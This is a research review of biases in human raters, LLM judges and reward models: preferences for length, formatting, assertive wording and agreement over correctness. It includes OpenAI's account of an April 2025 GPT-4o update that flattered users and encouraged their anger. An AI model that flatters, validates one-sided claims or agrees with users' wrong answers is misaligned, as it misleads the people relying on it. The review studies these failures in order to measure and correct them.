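The votes that Li and colleagues studied suggest one reason users choose pleasant but slightly wrong answers, which is that moderate errors barely affect their preferences. With other properties equal, users preferred the answer with fewer severe errors 62.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answer with fewer severe errors 76.2% of the time, but it had an advantage because it had also marked the errors.

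Many questions that invite flattery have no answer key. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on advice about conflicts with other people. In two of the studies, participants who used a flattering model rated its responses higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again than participants who used a less flattering one. But flattery also made people significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering model's responses were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view, which may explain this effect.

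This is the clearest evidence that people can like an answer without benefiting from it. If the developers had asked for ratings at the end of the conversation, the flattering model would have been rated higher, and a reward model trained on those ratings would have learned to favor it. A rating of the response doesn't capture the harm, which involves a third person and a later decision.

However, lower willingness to repair a conflict is not always harmful. Someone whose partner has treated them badly may be right not to apologise, and advice that supports them could be good. The participants also reported intentions, which may differ from what they later did. To distinguish good advice from flattery, researchers could have independent judges hear both sides and decide who was at fault. Good advice should make users more willing to apologise when they were at fault and less willing when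 they weren't, while flattery would make them less willing in both cases.

### Tests that separate liking from benefit

The simplest precaution is to hold the content fixed, so that raters can't be responding to better information. This works well for formatting, since a program can strip out bold type without changing the words. Length is harder to change on its own because, as *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* notes, even a rewording that adds no information may change an answer's fluency or style. For flattery, a researcher can delete praise like "What a thoughtful question!" without changing the advice, but can't remove agreement without changing what the answer claims.

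Even when the content is identical, a remaining preference may not be a mistake, because one version can still be easier to understand.

Researchers could also give raters three minutes for some pairs and half an hour with a search engine for others, assigning the pairs at random. If raters preferred long answers less when they had more time, that would suggest, as with assertive wording, that they had been using length as a substitute for checking. A stronger preference would be harder to interpret, because people in a hurry may avoid long answers to save time. Extra time could then increase the preference without making anyone's judgment better or worse.

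The wording of the question also matters. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately, and the average decided the winner. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences there than in datasets where raters gave a general preference. The chosen answers in UltraFeedback were 13% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 36% in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 made a general choice. The two datasets also contain different answers, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. Separate scores are still opinions, and a rater can overestimate an answer's truthfulness as easily as its overall quality.

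Measuring comprehension or task success avoids asking for an opinion. Each reader sees only one version, chosen at random, and then answers questions about the subject or carries out the task. A second group says which version it prefers. The results can be read together as follows:

| Readers prefer the version with the feature, and it makes their performance | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Better | The feature helps, and raters are right to like it |
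| No different | The preference is a matter of taste, or the feature helps in a way the test missed |
| Worse | The preference is a mistake if the task is what readers came for |

The measurement should also include reading time. If a long answer produces the same test scores as a short one but takes twice as long to read, it is worse for the reader.

Such tests need many more people than a preference study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of readers needed for each version is approximately

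$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting an increase in readers' success from 70% with prose to 75% with a list would take about 1,250 readers per version, or 2,500 in total, if each reader attempts one task. By comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 judgments per feature. If the list raised success to 80%, about 290 readers per version would be enough, and giving each reader several tasks would reduce that number further. The need for so many readers may help explain why researchers have much more data on what people like than on what helps them.

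An easier test is to have raters choose an answer, tell them what a careful check found, and see whether they still choose it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the longer answer, then learn that its extra paragraph describes a feature the product doesn't have. If only 30 still choose it, the original preference depended heavily on not knowing about the error. If 55 still choose it, most of them must value something else in the answer.

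Raters may also switch because the correction suggests what the researcher wants to hear. Researchers could tell a control group about an equally serious error in the shorter answer, or about a trivial error. If raters abandon the longer answer even after a trivial correction, the test is measuring deference. For advice about a quarrel, the correction could be the other person's account of what happened. After reading it, raters would say which advice they would rather have received. If they still preferred the flattering advice, hearing only one side could no longer explain their choice.

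## Testing reward models on questions with known answers

Telling raters about an error and asking them to choose again still relies on their judgment. When a question has a known right answer, a tester can test the reward model without raters. The tester takes a right answer and a wrong one, rewrites one of them to have more of some feature, and checks whether the reward model now scores the wrong answer higher than the right one. If it does, the feature's effect on the scores is harmful in that pair, even if raters like the feature.

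This approach draws on the reasoning in *JudgeBench*, where Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue that an answer should first follow the instruction, then be factually and logically correct, and only then suit people's taste in style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. Style decides only between answers that are equal on the first two criteria, so clear formatting can't make up for an error. This rule is easy to defend when the answer to a sum is wrong, but strict when an otherwise excellent essay has one wrong date.

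### Long and short solutions to the same problem

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available reward models this way. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training procedure but start from different language models. One of them led the public ranking on RewardBench 2 when the researchers wrote. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, uses an older kind of language model called DeBERTa.

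To test the effect of length, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They had the same model rewrite each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same final answer. The longer versions averaged 477 words. A reward model that rewards correctness rather than length should prefer the correct solution equally often at either length.

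| Reward model | Short correct solution beats the wrong one | Long correct solution beats the wrong one | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters) | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8 billion) | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8 billion) | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

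The older model performed at chance when the solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7% was almost entirely due to the extra words. It would presumably have picked a long wrong solution over a short correct one about as often, but the experiment included no long wrong solutions.

The four newer models penalised length. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for longer answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. AllenAI's model scored the wrong solution above the short correct solution 19% of the time, and above the long version of the correct solution 44% of the time. So lengthening the correct solution made the model switch to the wrong one on at least a quarter of the problems.

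Whether penalizing length is a fault depends on the standard used to judge the reward model. Bharadwaj's raters usually rejected lengthened answers, so a reward model that marks down long answers does well by their standard. If the standard is correctness, the same penalty is a fault whenever it makes a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Both judgments can be sound, since a reader may reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions without wanting a wrong one because it is shorter. A reward model combines everything into one score, and in these models the penalty for length was sometimes larger than the reward for being right.

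Some of the penalty may come from the rewriting rather than the added length. Only the long solutions had been rewritten, and Reber and colleagues showed that rewriting has side effects. The researchers describe checking the original solutions for correctness, but not the rewrites, and a small language model could easily have introduced a mistake while tripling the length of a solution. Shortening the long versions again and scoring the results would remove much of this doubt.

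### Hedged and direct answers

The test of hedging avoids the problem, because only the opening words change. The direct version begins "The answer is", and the hedged version begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Fein and colleagues used four sets of questions with known answers: a multiple-choice form of GSM8K, MMLU (academic and professional subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with tempting wrong answers) and BIG-bench (varied reasoning tasks). They hold that a reward model capable of the task should follow this ranking:

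$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

$C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $U$ is the expression of uncertainty.

None of the five models followed it. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table averages each model's results over the four sets of questions. The figures for direct correct answers come from adding the reported drop to the figures for hedged ones.

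| Reward model | Direct correct answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 50% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6 billion) | 59% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8 billion) | 76% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8 billion) | 75% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 73% | 46% | 27.1 |

On the maths questions, all five models preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged correct one more than half of the time.

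When both answers were wrong, the models should have preferred the hedged one, which is less misleading. But in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, they usually preferred the direct one. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which chose the hedged answer 62.6% of the time. On maths, the four newer models chose it less than 6% of the time.

The Skywork reward models preferred direct answers to hedged ones even on questions they got wrong. On questions they got right, they preferred the direct version of the correct answer in 91% to 100% of cases. On questions they got wrong, they preferred it in 79% to 100%. This preference might be justified if it appeared mainly on questions the models could answer themselves.

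In a further test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They correlated that label with whether the model had picked the correct answer without labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that the preferred confidence tracked the model's accuracy perfectly. The correlations for the five models ranged from about 0 to 0.35.

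These tests used an answer key and no human raters. People also tend to trust assertive answers, so comparing the reward models with raters might have made the models' preference for such answers seem normal. The answer key shows that this preference leads the models to score wrong answers above correct ones.

### What the ranking assumes

The answer key supports only the part of the ranking that places correct answers above incorrect ones. Preferring a direct correct answer to a hedged one, and a hedged error to a direct one, reflects views about honesty and harm, which Fein and colleagues openly present as normative. Someone could object to the first preference because, when a language model guesses and happens to be right, it ranks the version that hides the guess above the version that admits it.

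The ranking is easier to defend over many questions than on a single one. Let $p$ be the chance that the language model's answer is right. Let $k = r(C) - r(C+U)$ be what it loses by hedging a correct answer, and $g = r(I+U) - r(I)$ what it gains by hedging a wrong one. Hedging raises the expected reward when $(1-p)g > pk$, which means when

$$p < \frac{g}{g+k}$$

If $g$ and $k$ are equal, the language model does best to hedge whenever it is less than 50% sure. If $g$ is three times $k$, it should hedge whenever it is less than 75% sure. Such a ranking therefore rewards a language model for expressing doubt when it has reason to, though it sometimes rewards a lucky guess. But the ranking doesn't set $g$ and $k$, so developers still have to decide how much doubt is worth mentioning.

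The measured preferences are a problem wherever that threshold lies. If a reward model scores the direct version higher whether the answer is right or wrong, $k$ is positive and $g$ is negative, so hedging never raises the score.

### The order of the options and the user's guess

Some features have no plausible value to a reader, so any effect they have on a reward model's accuracy is an error, even if human raters share the bias. Fein and colleagues listed the possible answers in the question and moved the correct one from first to last. On the maths questions, this changed the older model's accuracy by 37 points and that of the Skywork model built on Llama by 24.

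The researchers also examined agreement with users, which is usually hard to distinguish from flattery because the user may be right. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to each question.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user suggests a wrong answer | Agrees when the user suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63% | 60% |
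| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6 billion) | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8 billion) | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8 billion) | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 31% | 89% |

AllenAI's model switched from the correct answer to the user's wrong one on more than half of these questions. The switches are hard to justify, because the filter ensured that the model had ranked the answers correctly before it saw the user's opinion. But the model may have preferred some correct answers by only a tiny margin, and the user's opinion could then be reasonable evidence. Comparing how often the model switched at narrow and wide margins would separate the two cases. The older model agreed with right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so it did little better than a model that ignored the facts.

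### Pairs with one defensible choice

Other researchers collect pairs in which one answer is clearly right and see how often a judge or reward model picks it. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction.

For one test set, researchers took 100 pairs of answers from existing preference data and edited or discarded any without an objectively better answer. The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that the wrong answer is meant to look good. For the largest adversarial group, the researchers matched each instruction with a similar but different one from the same dataset. The right answer was a weak language model's reply to the original instruction, and the wrong answer was a more polished reply to the other one. They dropped pairs that ChatGPT-based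 evaluators mostly judged correctly, then checked the rest by hand.

To verify the labels, Zeng and colleagues sampled 80 pairs and gave each to two members of their team who had not worked on the selection. The two agreed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 63% and 66% agreement in two earlier datasets of general preferences. Agreement does not prove accuracy, and these judges came from one research group. But they were answering a much narrower question than which reply is better, and anyone who doubts a label can check it by reading the instruction.

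| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human choices | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on language models' choices | 68.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |

On the adversarial pairs, the reward model trained on human choices preferred the answer that ignored the instruction about 62% of the time. This is partly because Zeng and colleagues had removed the pairs that a different set of evaluators found easy. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.8% with a prompt instruction to put the instruction being tested first. Adding a request to reason before choosing lowered it to 76.6%, and the researchers noticed that the reasoning often favored the better-looking answer.

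JudgeBench takes its labels from answer keys. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. This produced 350 pairs of right and wrong answers: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on programming. Because one model wrote both answers, they tend to be similar in style. An automatic checker graded each answer, a second language model graded it again, and the researchers dropped any answer on which the two grades differed. When they inspected these cases, they found that the checker had misgraded answers because of unusual formatting.

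Both graders checked the final answer, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning could pass. The filter makes this more likely because it keeps questions that the model answers sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, and drops those it reliably gets right. Many of the knowledge questions have ten options, and a model that guesses at random ten times has a 65% chance of producing such a mixture. A judge that rejected a lucky guess for its faulty reasoning would be marked wrong.

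The five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested were right on 59% to 64% of pairs, and four of them scored exactly 50% on programming. GPT-4o scored 57% when judging its own answers, and the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 81%. The reward models have a small advantage in this comparison because judges saw each pair in both orders and got no credit for conflicting verdicts. Random guessing would therefore score about 25% for a judge and 50% for a reward model.

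The LLMBar results date from 2023 and the newest judges in JudgeBench from early 2025, so current systems would probably do better. Researchers still use JudgeBench. For example, *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) uses it along with a second set of 270 pairs written by a Claude model. The closest figure for newer reward models comes from Fein and colleagues, whose five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2.

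A model can score low on such a test without being biased. Tan and colleagues found that language models judged answers about as accurately as they solved the problems (57% and 55% for GPT-4o), which suggests that models make many wrong choices because they can't solve the problem. To find out whether a feature causes errors, a tester has to keep the question the same and change only that feature, as Fein and colleagues did. The drop in accuracy then measures the feature's effect, regardless of how well the model solves the problems.

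### Where there is no key

Maths, programming and many questions of fact have answer keys, but tone, advice and most writing don't. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their study covers only tasks with checkable answers. In ordinary chatbot conversations, they found that scores rose or fell slightly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing, with correlations averaging about 0.1 in size. They call this contamination, but without an answer key they can't rule out that some language models typically write better answers.

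A developer also can't assume that a feature will have the same effect on questions without answer keys, because its effect varies even among questions that have them. AllenAI's model scored a hedged wrong answer higher than a direct one 5.6% of the time on maths and 62.6% on PlausibleQA. For the Skywork model built on Llama, moving the correct option changed accuracy by 24 points on maths and not at all on BIG-bench. The length experiment used only grade-school maths, where a complete solution gains little from more words. In an answer about chest pain, an extra paragraph might contain the most important warning. A cheerful tone is harmless in a maths solution, but it could make the risk seem small in a reply to someone who plans to stop taking a medicine.

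The answer key also can't be used to rank two correct answers, and most pairs will be of this kind as language models improve. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, at most 9.5% of pairs of its answers will contain one right and one wrong. In the remaining pairs, about nine out of ten, a reward model with a strong preference for lists could choose the answer with a list without failing the test.

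### When formatting predicts the right answer

Even well-founded labels can correlate with style. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for such patterns automatically. GPT-4o looks at examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small test that a program can run, such as whether an answer contains a Markdown header. Ravuru and Srivastava keep a pattern only if it predicts the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

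They applied the search to each subset of RewardBench 2 separately. In the factuality subset, where the better answer is supposed to be the correct one, 47% of the answers with Markdown headers were labelled as better. The reported odds of being the better answer were 2.83 times as high with headers as without, which implies a 24% chance for answers without headers. Answers with headers were therefore roughly twice as likely to be labelled as correct, although a header can't make a statement true. Words such as "renowned" and "famous" were associated with the rejected answers.

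In the maths subset, 86% of the answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were labelled as better, possibly because the language model that used the phrase was also good at maths. In the safety subset, apologies and refusals strongly predicted the preferred answer, which is correct behaviour rather than an artefact if the request was harmful. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns predicted the label.

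Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns. This matters because a pattern with a high odds ratio may not affect a model. For a different task, they selected ten patterns in a dataset about logical relations between sentences. The one with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, had no reliable effect on either of the two classifiers they trained.

If a reward model favors headers, it could gain accuracy on the factuality subset without evaluating any facts. A developer who removed that preference might see accuracy fall and conclude that the change had made the model worse at judging facts. Removing the headers from every answer before scoring would show how much of the accuracy depended on them.

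## Expert and adjudicated labels where no answer key exists

Neither a legal memo nor a reply to someone in distress has an answer key. A tester who doubts the raters' choices on such answers needs better judges, and experts are the obvious choice. Hosking and his co-authors found many more factual errors than their raters did, and Wu and Aji's graduates marked down absurd claims that the crowd did not penalize. But a careful reader can look up a factual error, and it is less clear that experts are also harder to sway with length, formatting or agreement.

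### What clinically trained readers notice

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied about 9,000 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They separated three things a supportive reply can do: soothe the user, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, and endorse the user's view of what happened and who was to blame. Soothing the user was almost unrelated to endorsing their view.

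When the researchers told the model to answer as a close friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than it did with no instruction. When they told it to answer as a licensed therapist, it endorsed less and reframed more. Lay raters found the versions similarly helpful and desirable, so preference labels would barely reflect the difference. A majority of lay raters recognised only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained annotators had identified, although they correctly found no endorsement in 86% of the replies without one.

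The 60% covers only cases where both trained annotators agreed, so it excludes borderline ones. Their labels also record what a reply did but don't show whether it helped, because the user may have been right about who was to blame. Within those limits, the annotators could see a difference that lay readers often missed.

### Lawyers comparing legal work

Experts may be better than other raters at describing what an answer does, yet still choose between answers in much the same way. The most detailed evidence comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers judged work on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or answering the arguments in an opponent's brief. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI supplied the other 40.

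The researchers needed a quality ranking that didn't come from the lawyers, so they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The instruction set the same level for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of varying quality and judged this one realistic for the work of junior lawyers. The model wrote 50 versions of each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same documents.

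For each task, a lawyer received one output at each level and either compared the outputs in pairs or scored each with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. Other legal experts had written the rubrics for those tasks.

| | Comparing two outputs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| How often the higher-level output won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
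| Correlation of the pooled ranking with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% in the second row. Comparison recovered the intended order 12.7 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 18.6. The rubrics separated the levels poorly because outputs from different levels got the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

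The lawyers look far more accurate by the correlation of 0.908 than by the 66.9% figure because the correlation pools their judgments. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 judgments. If every lawyer independently favored the higher level 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 would favor it 93% of the time. Pooling amplifies whatever the lawyers have in common, which could be an ability to recognize quality or a preference for something that correlates with quality.

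Yang and colleagues value the 242 hours of work at about $48,500, using $1,000 an hour for the law-firm lawyers and $125 for the rest. Nobody paid that sum, because many of the lawyers worked for free. At $125 an hour for everyone, the total would be about $30,000. At the original rates, a typical comparison costs $4 from a Snorkel lawyer and $32 from a law-firm lawyer. Bharadwaj's raters earned a dollar per submission.

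### The same lawyers with length reversed

In 99.3% of the original pairs, the higher-level output was also the longer one. The excellent outputs were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. A lawyer who always chose the longer output would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly, so the lawyers can't have judged by length alone. But the 66.9% doesn't show how much of their preference was due to quality.

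Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent output stayed the same, but the model lengthened the intermediate one to reverse the difference in word count. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now chose the supposedly weaker work more often than not.

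To divide the original preference into parts, the researchers used a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the advantage associated with being longer, and $Q$ is everything else that favors the excellent output. Subtracting one equation from the other gives an $L$ of 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for $Q$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the lawyers beat chance.

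That share depends on two assumptions. One is that being longer helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it. But reversing a gap in words doesn't reverse the ratio, because 2,000 words against 1,000 is two to one and 3,000 against 2,000 is three to two. If lawyers respond to proportions, the 66% is too low. They may instead respond only to which output is longer, since in the original data the excellent and good outputs did about as well with the largest gaps (65.7%) as with the smallest (64.0%).

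The other assumption, that rewriting changed only length, is harder to believe. A model writing 3,000 words instead of 1,000 will probably cover more material. If the extra coverage was useful and cut the excellent output's remaining lead by 10 points, $L$ would be only 8.3 points, or 41% of the original advantage. If padding instead made the rewritten output worse and increased the lead by 5 points, $L$ would be 15.8 points, or 78%.

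Even under both assumptions, the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues also stress that length in legal work may reflect attention to exceptions and detail, so $L$ is not a measure of error. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that making the weaker document longer can reverse practising lawyers' choices. If lawyers and raters both preferred the longer of two answers, their agreement would therefore not show that it was better.

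The same model predicts that the excellent output would win 57% of the time if neither output were longer. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, so much of comparison's advantage over rubrics may also come from length. Repeating the rubric scoring with length reversed would have tested this, but the researchers didn't do it.

Lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the higher-level output 74.3% of the time, while the seven with at least 20 years did so 55.7% of the time. The senior lawyers may have been worse judges of these documents, or they may have been less impressed by long ones. Either would lower the figure, because length closely tracked intended quality in this data.

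### When users approved and testers had doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after having to choose between experts who were uneasy about it and users who liked it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account.

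The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive feedback from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

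Here, expert judgment was right where user approval was misleading, but the experts' warning was vague. They worried more about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. This is also a single case, reported afterwards by the company that made the mistake. Testers may often feel uneasy about harmless updates, and the account gives no figures on how often this happens. OpenAI has since said it will block a release on such qualitative evidence even when user tests look good.

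A specific complaint would have been easier to act on. If the testers had counted how often the model agreed with a false or one-sided claim, OpenAI could have compared the new version with the old one.

### How adjudication works

Adjudication is a way to turn an expert's impression into a label that someone else can check. Suppose two answers explain when a tenant may withhold rent, and the longer one adds a paragraph about giving notice. Raters prefer the longer answer. An adjudication could go like this:

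1. Two housing lawyers judge the pair separately, without knowing that the test is about length.
2. They look up the notice rule and record what they find and where.
3. They answer narrow questions. Do both answers give the same advice? Is the added paragraph true? Would a tenant need it?
4. Where their answers to a question differ, they discuss that question. Their first answers stay on file.
5. If they still disagree, a third lawyer decides, or they record that there is no fact of the matter about which answer is better.

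Separate first judgments matter because two experts can agree after a discussion only because one deferred to the other. Researchers need the first judgments to measure how much experts disagree, while the label comes from the last step. Although discussion can bring out a statute that one lawyer overlooked, it can't remove a preference both lawyers already shared.

Evidence checking already happens on a fairly large scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators checked preference pairs for the second generation of Skywork reward models. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots, but had to make the final judgment themselves. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. That is much cheaper than a lawyer's time,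 but five minutes is too short to check the reasoning in a contract dispute, even if it is long enough to confirm a date.

### Narrow questions and three kinds of tie

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, show what narrow questions add. They studied answers that display source titles, citation markers or blocks of evidence, which may be decorative or may give the reader something to check. Two graduate students familiar with language model evaluation examined pairs of answers without knowing which answer was supposed to be better.

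For pairs that might differ in quality, the students first said whether the final answers were equivalent, whether one answer had more complete support, whether one had more specific reasoning, and whether the citations added any substance. They then chose an answer or declared a tie. For pairs meant to be equivalent, they used a shorter set of labels that included "unclear".

| Designed difference between the answers | Pairs | How often the two students agreed | Main result |
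|---|---|---|---|
| Only the display of sources | 200 | 92% | Both judged 183 pairs equivalent |
| Slightly less specific reasoning in one | 100 | 96% | Both preferred the more specific answer in 1 pair |
| A missing or weak step in the support for one | 100 | 100% | Both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs |

A tie means something different in each row. It is the correct verdict when only the display differs. When one response's reasoning is slightly less specific, a tie means the difference is too small for people to rank reliably. When one response is missing a supporting step, a tie is usually a mistake.

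The distinction mattered when Zhao and colleagues tried to stop language models from favoring citations. With an ordinary instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of pairs with the same content. Under the strictest instruction, it had to declare a tie whenever two final answers were equally correct. The preference for citations disappeared, but GPT-5.5 picked the better-supported answer in only 2% of the pairs with a missing step. A tester who measured only the citation preference would have called the repair a success. Removing a reward model's preference for lists or length carries the same risk, and labels for support and content would expose it.

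The students agreed almost perfectly partly because the researchers had used templates to remove a step from one answer in each pair, which left a definite omission to find. For a further set of 50 financial questions, two other annotators disagreed about one pair, and a third person settled it. Real answers are often better in one respect and worse in another, so a rater can answer the narrow questions clearly and still be unsure which answer is better overall. A lawyer may agree that the added paragraph is true and that few tenants need it, but not know how to weigh the two.

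### Recording that neither answer is better

Liu and colleagues discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't tell which answer was better. In some of these pairs, both answers asked the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording. Discarding them saves effort, but it also removes the pairs that could teach a reward model that a feature shouldn't affect the score.

A tie can go into the training data as half a vote for each answer. With a score gap of $\Delta$ between the answers, the Bradley-Terry loss is then

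$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero. If adjudicators find that a list and a paragraph serve the reader equally well, this label pushes the two scores together. Without it, the reward model's preference for lists depends entirely on pairs in which somebody picked a winner.

The record should distinguish such a tie from two other outcomes. Adjudicators may lack the evidence to decide, though a better-informed expert could still do so. Or they may agree on all the facts but want different things from an answer, as when one reader wants blunt advice and another wants encouragement. Giving each answer half a vote would misrepresent this second case, because each reader does have a preference.

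### How many pairs can evidence settle?

The Skywork data give a rough idea of how many preference pairs have an answer that evidence could settle. Liu and colleagues had language models label pairs as objective or subjective, and the models labeled about 75% as objective. People who checked a sample of 500 items accepted 87.4% of the labels. Depending on the direction of the errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%.

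Coding and requests for information made up over 70% of this collection, so the share would probably be lower among conversations about relationships or creative writing. An objective pair may also lack an answer key. For example, someone would have to look up a film's plot to check whether a summary of it is accurate.

To compare ways of labelling, the researchers had a set of human-verified pairs labelled again:

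| Who labelled the pairs again | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Combining people with language models raised agreement by six points over people alone on objective pairs, but by only one point on subjective ones. This would be expected if the tools mainly help people check facts. However, the table measures agreement with labels that people had produced with the same kinds of tools, which gives methods that use those tools an advantage. If a chatbot suggested the same mistake for both sets of labels, it would count as agreement.

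The annotators also followed guidelines that language models drafted for each pair and people edited. This makes labels more consistent, but a guideline that calls for a thorough answer allows annotators to count length in an answer's favor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the structure may miss minority preferences.

### How often experts disagree

Experts comparing long answers agree about as often as ordinary raters do. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts from a pool of 16 judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts made the same choice 71.4% of the time, close to the 72.6% for the contractors who labelled answers for InstructGPT. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the report pairs.

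Researchers often convert such figures to kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With two equally popular options, chance agreement is 50%, so 71.4% becomes $(0.714-0.5)/(1-0.5)$, or 0.43. The value varied by topic, and *MATRI* (2026), which evaluates an assistant for maternal health questions, found even larger differences between the qualities its experts rated.

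| Experts' task | Topic or quality | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better research report | Law and regulation | 0.50 |
| Choose the better research report | Science and technology | 0.48 |
| Choose the better research report | Daily life | 0.37 |
| Choose the better research report | Arts | 0.35 |
| Rate an answer on maternal health | Correctness | 0.45 |
| Rate an answer on maternal health | Fit with the local setting | 0.37 |
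| Rate an answer on maternal health | Communication quality | 0.14 |

The two studies use different versions of kappa, so kappa values can be safely compared only within a study. The maternal-health figures are also imprecise, because they come from 59 answers and each pair of experts rated at most 39 of the same answers. Kappa can be low even when experts give similar ratings, if nearly every answer gets the same rating, so Zhao and colleagues avoided it in their own study.

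Still, both studies found more agreement where facts matter more. This is a problem for using experts to judge tone or formatting, because agreement was lowest on communication quality, the category closest to both. One expert's verdict on whether a friendlier tone improves an answer may not reliably predict another's.

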